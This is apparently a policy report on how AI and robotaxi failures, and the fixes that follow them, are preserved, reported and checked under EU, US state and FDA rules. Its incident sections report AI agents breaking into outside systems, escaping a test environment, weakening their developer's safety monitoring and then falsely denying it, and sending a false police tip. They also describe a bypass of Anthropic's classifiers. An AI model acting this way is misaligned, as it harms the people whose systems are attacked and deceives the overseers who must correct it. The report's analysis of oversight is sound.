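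In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar, so an auditor could afford to test a service every week. But if the tests were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per test would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a 1% rate would still give a 41% chance. Gao and colleagues used the 1% rate and flagged a service only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests, which is a sensible precaution before accusing a provider.

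### What newer tests add, and why they suit patches less well

A provider could also send only some requests to a different model, which a comparison of averages may miss. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by scoring each answer separately. The score measures how much more surprising the answer is, under the model the provider claims to run, than that model's own answers usually are:

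z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the expected surprise at that point under the model, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. The auditor picks the one temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which corrects for most of the effect of honest differences in settings. She then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than the genuine model produces under a range of ordinary settings.

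The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions in the short-answer comparisons when it was set to allow for the same differences between honest services.

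Detection was worst when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. *API-TAIL* never detected it when it handled 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it handled 25%. A patched model may resemble its predecessor even more closely than those two releases resembled each other.

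The test also tolerates changes in temperature and system prompt, since an honest provider may make them. But an unannounced patch may consist of those same changes, so the test could miss it. Someone looking for such a patch would do better to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which she must have collected before the incident.

*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Holding the settings constant is also getting harder. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 21, 2026 version of its API rejects any request that sets the temperature. If the answers then change, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed a default setting or the model.

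### What EU law requires developers to keep

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or medical devices, must investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. A chatbot in ordinary use would usually fall outside this rule. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendment left the rule's wording unchanged.

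The rule doesn't guarantee that the failed version will survive. It restricts investigations, and a provider could argue that an emergency patch is a repair instead. A regulator could answer that the same paragraph counts corrective action as part of the investigation. Even then, the provider only has to inform the authorities. The paragraph doesn't require it to wait for a reply or keep a copy, so it could email them and overwrite the failed version immediately afterwards.

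The logging rules are also limited. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but for most systems the article doesn't explicitly require the log to include the input, the output or the software version. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record, among other things, the input data that led to a match.

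Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. That is a short time for investigating a patch: NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school bus fix more than 13 months after the Atlanta incident. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could have a full description of a system after the logs of what it did have been deleted. None of these articles requires the provider to keep a working copy of a replaced version.

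Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but the amendment also delayed the logging articles and the rules that define a high-risk system. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 73(6) therefore seems to apply to hardly anyone before December 2027.

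They also give developers an awkward incentive to choose narrow filters over thorough repairs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, explains that further units of an older system can be sold without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. That exemption might survive a narrow filter but not a thorough repair.

### Who can run a retired model?

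Some developers keep old weights voluntarily. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. The promise doesn't mention system prompts, filters or tool settings, so by itself it would preserve only one of the parts an auditor needs.

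Outsiders generally can't test the stored models. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and the company acknowledges that researchers can no longer use it for comparative studies. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Mythos 5, the model in AISI's July incident, will remain available until at least June 9, 2027. Once it is retired, an outside team would probably need Anthropic's help to repeat the replay experiments.

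The one exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users and to researchers who apply, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to how many it serves.

Cost is a good reason not to serve every old model to the public, but a weaker reason to refuse an auditor, who may need a model for only a week. Storage is cheap by comparison. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

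### Copying before changing

A developer whose system is hurting people should stop it at once. This can conflict with preserving the evidence, but the developer can usually stop the system without altering it. They can switch it off, disconnect its tools or send users to an earlier version, and keep the failed version unchanged.

In the canteen example, the company could suspend the allergy assistant, then save the scanned stew recipe, the assistant's answer, its instructions and settings, and the identity of the model. It would add the rule about groundnuts only after saving these, which would take minutes. The canteen could check recipes by hand in the meantime.

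An agent in the middle of a task is harder to preserve for examination, because shutting it down can erase its working memory. An anonymous compliance guide, *Evidence Preservation (Art. 73(6))*, suggests software that automatically saves a system's state after any critical alert, before or at the moment of shutdown. If the automatic copy fails and someone is in danger, the developer should stop the agent anyway, even if its memory is lost.

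The developer could also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the saved files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that she was testing the same files, and the regulator would never need to hold the weights. The hash wouldn't prove that those files were in use when the system failed, so the logs should also record it during normal operation.

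Copying is hardest to justify when the evidence is other people's conversations. On May 13, 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) reports that the order covered data OpenAI would normally have deleted, either automatically or at a user's request. OpenAI objected, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) explains why a judge refused in June to reconsider the order. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), so for over four months users had no say in whether the company kept private chats they had deleted.

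To investigate an incident, the developer can keep just the affected conversations and a random sample of similar ones, with names removed where possible. It also needs to count the relevant uses to measure how often the failure occurs, but it can then delete the text. Someone has to decide early which conversations are relevant, though, and the deleted ones may contain evidence of a cause that nobody suspected.

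Security is another reason to restrict access. Stored weights are worth stealing, and a version that attacked real companies may be more dangerous than its replacement. Auditors could run their tests on the developer's machines, with the model cut off from the internet. They should check that isolation themselves, since Anthropic's four incidents happened in exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection.

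## What must developers report about a failure and its fix?

A regulator who cannot run the failed version of an AI system has to rely on what the developer reports about it. As of December 2026, American and European rules for the most advanced AI models require developers to report some failures quickly, but none requires anyone outside the company to check whether the fix worked. The US state laws don't even require the developer to describe the fix. The closest thing to a required check is in medicine, where a manufacturer and the regulator can agree in advance on the tests a changed device must pass.

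### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which their laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect at the start of 2027.

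All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it in nearly the same words. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only trigger that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise for Hitler would not have qualified.

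California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

The reports can be very short. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on incidents, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The other two states list the same items. A developer could cover them in one paragraph without giving the software version, the cause or the fix.

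A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. After 72 hours a developer often won't know the cause, so the state could receive a report written before the investigation and never learn the result. A short deadline works well for a first warning, but the state would also need a compulsory second report to learn about the fix. Developers may file more readily when the form is simple, and officials can still ask questions, but none of these laws requires them to ask.

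The public will learn even less. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the reports that California shares with legislators and the governor, CalMatters (2025) reported. Because the summaries won't name companies, nobody outside government can use them to connect an incident with the same company's later releases or to compile patch histories.

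Developers must also publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. But each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, so a new filter or system prompt might never require a report. The report doesn't have to mention an incident that prompted the change.

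### Illinois's audits

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the work, but may forbid copying or require that documents be read on its premises. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

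The audit covers the part of the law that requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported everything it should have. The framework must, however, describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promised there to retest a model a month after any fix, the auditor could check that it had, but she would have little to check if it promised only an appropriate response. In both cases she reports on compliance, and a developer can comply fully even if its fix fails.

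Past incidents don't affect whether a company may operate in Illinois. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state, but it covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Fines for breaking the law, for example by not reporting an incident, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer that reported ten critical incidents on time would owe no fines for them. This removes one reason to hide failures, but a long record of failed fixes also has no formal consequence.

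### Corrective measures in the EU

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's spokesman has said that a developer has to be precise about the measures it intends to take, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

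The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out how to report one. Its Safety and Security chapter gives developers between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers should explain the cause and what they have done or plan to do about it. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

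The code goes further than the state laws because it requires developers to report the cause and the fix to the regulator. But it doesn't require an independent test of the fix, and 60 days may be too short to tell whether a rare failure has stopped. The code also doesn't require another report a year later, when there would be more evidence.

The Act never mentions near misses, but Hennis points out that under the code they can oblige a developer to reassess its entire safety framework or update its report on a model. Past failures can therefore influence later safety decisions, but the company makes those decisions itself. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, The Next Web reported in August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No rule sets how many failures, or failed fixes, would lead it to do either.

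The Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, which includes Article 73(6) on altering a system under investigation, will apply to hardly anyone before December 2027.

### Medical devices: agreeing on the test first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. AI devices may need such changes often, so a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the manufacturer can make the changes described in an approved plan without a new application. FDA staff explained in a 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that the plans are optional.

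FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a manufacturer's plan list the intended changes, explain how each one will be developed and tested, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be separate from the training data and usually come from different hospitals or other sites. A 2025 version with the same title replaced this guidance in August 2025, and its summary describes the same three-part plan.

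Suppose a device detects lung tumours on X-rays, and its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the device on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 95% of tumours in the test images and does no worse than before on images from older scanners. If the new version finds only 93%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, or switch to an easier test after seeing the result. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or go to court.

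The FDA also limits how far a device can drift through a series of small changes. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

These plans are of limited use after an incident because they cover changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If the X-ray device started missing tumours in patients with pacemakers and the plan didn't mention pacemakers, a significant fix would probably need a new application. The manufacturer also runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not intend to review changes made under a plan again when it considers a later application. But the FDA can require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work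 as intended under the plan. It also recommends that the labelling describe the changes made and the device's current performance, which would give doctors part of a patch history.

Under the 2024 guidance, the FDA may also refuse in some cases to clear a plan because the manufacturer has a history of breaking quality control rules. This history concerns how the company works rather than how often its devices have failed. If the FDA refuses the plan, the company may have to ask before making significant changes.

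### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the developer describe the fix? | Who must check that it worked? | Can past failures affect permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | Nobody outside the company, though the AI Office can ask questions | Possibly, but no rule says when |
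| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days | No | Nobody | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | No | Nobody | No |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | No | Nobody; from 2028 an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework | No |
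| FDA change plans | A planned change, not a failure (separate rules cover injuries and malfunctions) | Approval of the plan before the change | Yes, in advance | The manufacturer, using criteria the FDA has approved | Yes, if the manufacturer has broken quality rules |

Lawmakers have concentrated on how soon a developer must report a failure. State requirements differ most on this deadline, which is three days in one state and 15 in another, but none requires the developer to describe the fix. In road safety, Waymo's recall filing described its school bus fix in enough detail for NHTSA to check later incidents against it. A state official who received only the items on New York's list would have no description of the fix to use in such a check.

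### What happened in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September, about a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

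A 72-hour deadline would have eliminated most of that month's delay, if the breach had qualified, but not the weeks before OpenAI knew. Anthropic had the same problem with an internal research agent that started filling in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reported that the authorities heard about it months later, apparently because Anthropic had only just found the incidents in old logs. The deadlines in the state laws start only once the developer knows something, and a company that rarely searches its logs will know less. Anthropic also called the agent "non-frontier". If its model falls below the states' computing threshold, none of the three laws requires a report, whatever harm it does.

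Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break into outside systems. They also found no break-in that had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November. After the visa and police incidents, the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose all known incidents of this kind immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. As Kahn describes it, the order deals with the damage to others, not with repairing the agent.

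Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. These two cases come closest to meeting the states' reporting trigger for deceiving a developer. But OpenAI could argue that the agents misunderstood their instructions, or that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The developer is also the first to judge whether to report.

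The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an Axios report that on October 14 the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a demand can cover records of a fix even if no law required the company to report it. But an agency has to decide to investigate first, and the company may not have kept the records.

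### Does the AI Act cover incidents during testing?

The EU's AI Office also sent information requests to both companies, after judging that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The requests concern an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

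Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that the developer had put such an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

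Scannell's argument fits the purpose of the exemption, which lets developers test models before they are ready for sale. But the Commission would leave tests alone if their effects stay inside the laboratory, and the owner of a hacked system suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. If Scannell is right, a developer would not have to tell the AI Office about the fix either, even if it later sold a product built on the same weights.

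The Commission also has to show that the event was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably wasn't one, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The dispute about testing doesn't arise under the US state laws, because their definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers a model's development and deployment, but their harm threshold would still exclude most escapes.

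OpenAI has reported at least one incident that it may not have been required to report. It filed a serious incident report about the dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over, although Hennis could not see how the event met the Act's definition. Under the code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes such reports easier to file. The Commission has not disclosed when it received the report or which article OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported promptly.

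### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could follow a fix for months. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that bank supervisors station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

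OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's staff at Anthropic can probably see patch records, since employees need them for their own work. At OpenAI, access depends on the scope each organisation has agreed. Neither company appears to have promised its evaluators a complete patch history, and without one, evaluators would have to know about a fix before they could ask for its records. Redacting the date of a fix or the part of the system it changed would also prevent readers from comparing the system's behaviour before and after.

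METR has less authority at Anthropic than bank examiners have at a bank. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away or limit what they look at, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Still, METR has investigated the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission, and evaluators who stay inside a company could return to an incident like that a year later and count how often the failure had recurred.

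## What has a withdrawn system had to show before it returned?

A regulator has the most influence over a fix while the system is out of use, because the developer wants it back in use. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. In 2026 it barred Waymo, another robotaxi company, from its freeways, and the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. The developers had to convince officials that they had dealt with the known failure, but none of these regulators is known to have published a numerical standard that the system had to meet.

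### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

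Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

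Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and share new safeguards so that others can test them. MeriTalk reported that access returned after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and wider cooperation. The models therefore returned partly because of evidence about the fix and partly because of commitments that nobody could check yet.

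The 99% figure is weak evidence about the safeguards as a whole because it covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block. An auditor would need to know how many attempts the figure is based on, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give that number or describe how much the attempts varied. The announcement acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests but doesn't say how many more, which an auditor would also need to know.

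Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

CAISI's test should be better evidence, since its researchers work outside the company and examined more than one classifier. But the public knows the result only from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, this finding doesn't explain why the models had to be withdrawn on June 12 or what made them acceptable on June 30.

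### Was the bypass serious enough to justify the order?

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its own tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it says the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. A universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, and the company said at the end of June that nobody had found one.

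Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, a summary by the blogger ypyl (2026), reports that Anthropic warned on June 12 that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. This is a good argument against withdrawing a model over just any bypass, but it is less persuasive about this one because Anthropic was judging its own failure and had a lot to lose.

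The administration has explained its view only briefly. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a description that doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat a test.

Officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. When officials heard of a bypass three days after the release, they could not have known at once how far it went. This reasoning is weaker for Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to work with fewer safeguards.

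Lawyers criticised the order's secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The likely basis was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. The article calls the order's breadth unprecedented and urges the department to explain the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other companies' models might have similar weaknesses. It also mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Without a published condition for the system's return, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met a standard or negotiated a settlement.

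Within a month of its return, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during AISI's July test. AISI had switched off some of the safeguards, so the incident is not evidence about the new classifier. But the June review, as Anthropic describes it, dealt with people misusing the models, whereas in July the model attacked an outsider on its own initiative. A better classifier for users' requests would not have shown whether the model was likely to do that.

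### Waymo's first return to the freeways

Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways twice in the spring of 2026 and decided itself when they could return. The dates up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, and the later dates come from press reports.

| Date | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cases of cars passing ramp closure signs and entering planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
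| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June | None listed | Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, began updating them on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cases of cars in closed lanes | Waymo kept driving on freeways |
| November 9 | Three more cases | California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere |

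After the May incidents, Waymo's safety committee decided to keep the restrictions until the company had identified and addressed the root causes. The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down near them. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The filing mentions no test by anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that service had resumed in Phoenix, with other cities to follow.

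Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, had already questioned this way of deciding. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he pointed out that Waymo had applied a quick fix to each of three problems (flooded roads, school buses and construction zones) and had further incidents each time. He asked what had changed to make the next fix more believable.

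After three failed fixes out of three, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 20% chance of holding. But Koopman picked these three because they had failed. Including Waymo's fix for collisions with gates, which seems to have held, raises the figure to 33%, and including fixes that outsiders never heard about might raise it much further. Even so, the three failures gave Waymo a reason to have someone else check the June update before its cars went back.

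### Did the November failures have the same cause?

The cars behaved much the same in the autumn as in the spring, but the public evidence doesn't show that the cause was the same. The June filing gives two possible causes for the May incidents: the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For the later incidents, Waymo has said only that a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

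California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated the failures as a single pattern. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesman said that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar ones on May 18. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, much as had happened in May. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. This moving roadblock had no cones or signs, so software that recognised every construction zone could still have failed there.

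The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Some of the later incidents may therefore have involved cars that the June remedy was not designed for. Waymo filed a second recall the same day for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, after a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. That defect has a different description and its own update, which Waymo completed on November 6.

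The incident counts don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Waymo's total weekly mileage grew by about half between the spring and late November, which suggests a lower rate per mile. But nobody has published its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars encountered, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring. The incidents also came in groups, with seven on one day in May, so they count as fewer than 24 independent observations.

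Whatever the software reason for each case, an auditor can still conclude that the June update did not do what road workers needed, which was to keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes.

### Waymo's crash record and California's conditions

Waymo's general safety record is much better than this sequence suggests. Potter noted that the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If its cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, every month of the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will travel with human drivers instead.

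However, these figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has paused them twice since, so most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence about what happens when a car drives at high speed into a lane full of workers. The DMV closed the freeways to Waymo and left the streets open, which was consistent with both sets of evidence.

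To return, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). This condition is better than the one in June because it covers more than the failures already seen and an outside body will judge the evidence. But the DMV has not said publicly how much evidence is sufficient, nor has it given a timetable. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane defect was keeping its cars off freeways.

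### Cruise and the missing video

California had previously suspended a robotaxi company, Cruise, after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

DMV officials met with Cruise the next day and watched video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The officials learned this from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise said publicly that it had shared the material promptly.

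On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver. To carry passengers without a safety driver again, it had to show the department that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension".

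Cruise could have met only half of that condition with new software. The DMV could have tested a patch that kept a car still after a collision, but no patch could have made up for Cruise leaving the worst part of the crash out of its account. Officials normally judge a fix by the company's incident counts and test results, and after such an omission they have to doubt those too. The DMV would have needed records it could check without relying on Cruise, such as complete sensor logs for every collision.

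Nobody learned what Cruise would have had to show to return. A later California State Assembly paper lists the company as having lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

### Blocking the known failure or meeting a standard

A system allowed to return because its known failure has been blocked can still fail in other ways. Waymo's April measures addressed the closures its cars had missed in Phoenix, but a month later its cars missed another kind of closure in the Bay Area. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by letting an excluded trading desk return only when it meets published limits stricter than the ones it failed.

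The DMV could set a similar limit for Waymo, for example by requiring evidence, at 95% confidence, that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the freeway closures they meet. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. It could collect them with trained specialists behind the wheel, counting every time the specialist had to take over. The sample would have to include ramps, cones and police roadblocks in several cities. If the software changed substantially during testing, the earlier closures would count for less.

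Regulators often cannot write such a standard before a failure, because they did not foresee it, but they can write one after the failure and before they see the fix. That order keeps both regulators and developers from choosing a test that the fix happens to pass. Writing the standard takes time, and users go without the system while they wait. Developers can also train a system to meet a published standard, so regulators should publish the pass mark and keep the test cases secret.

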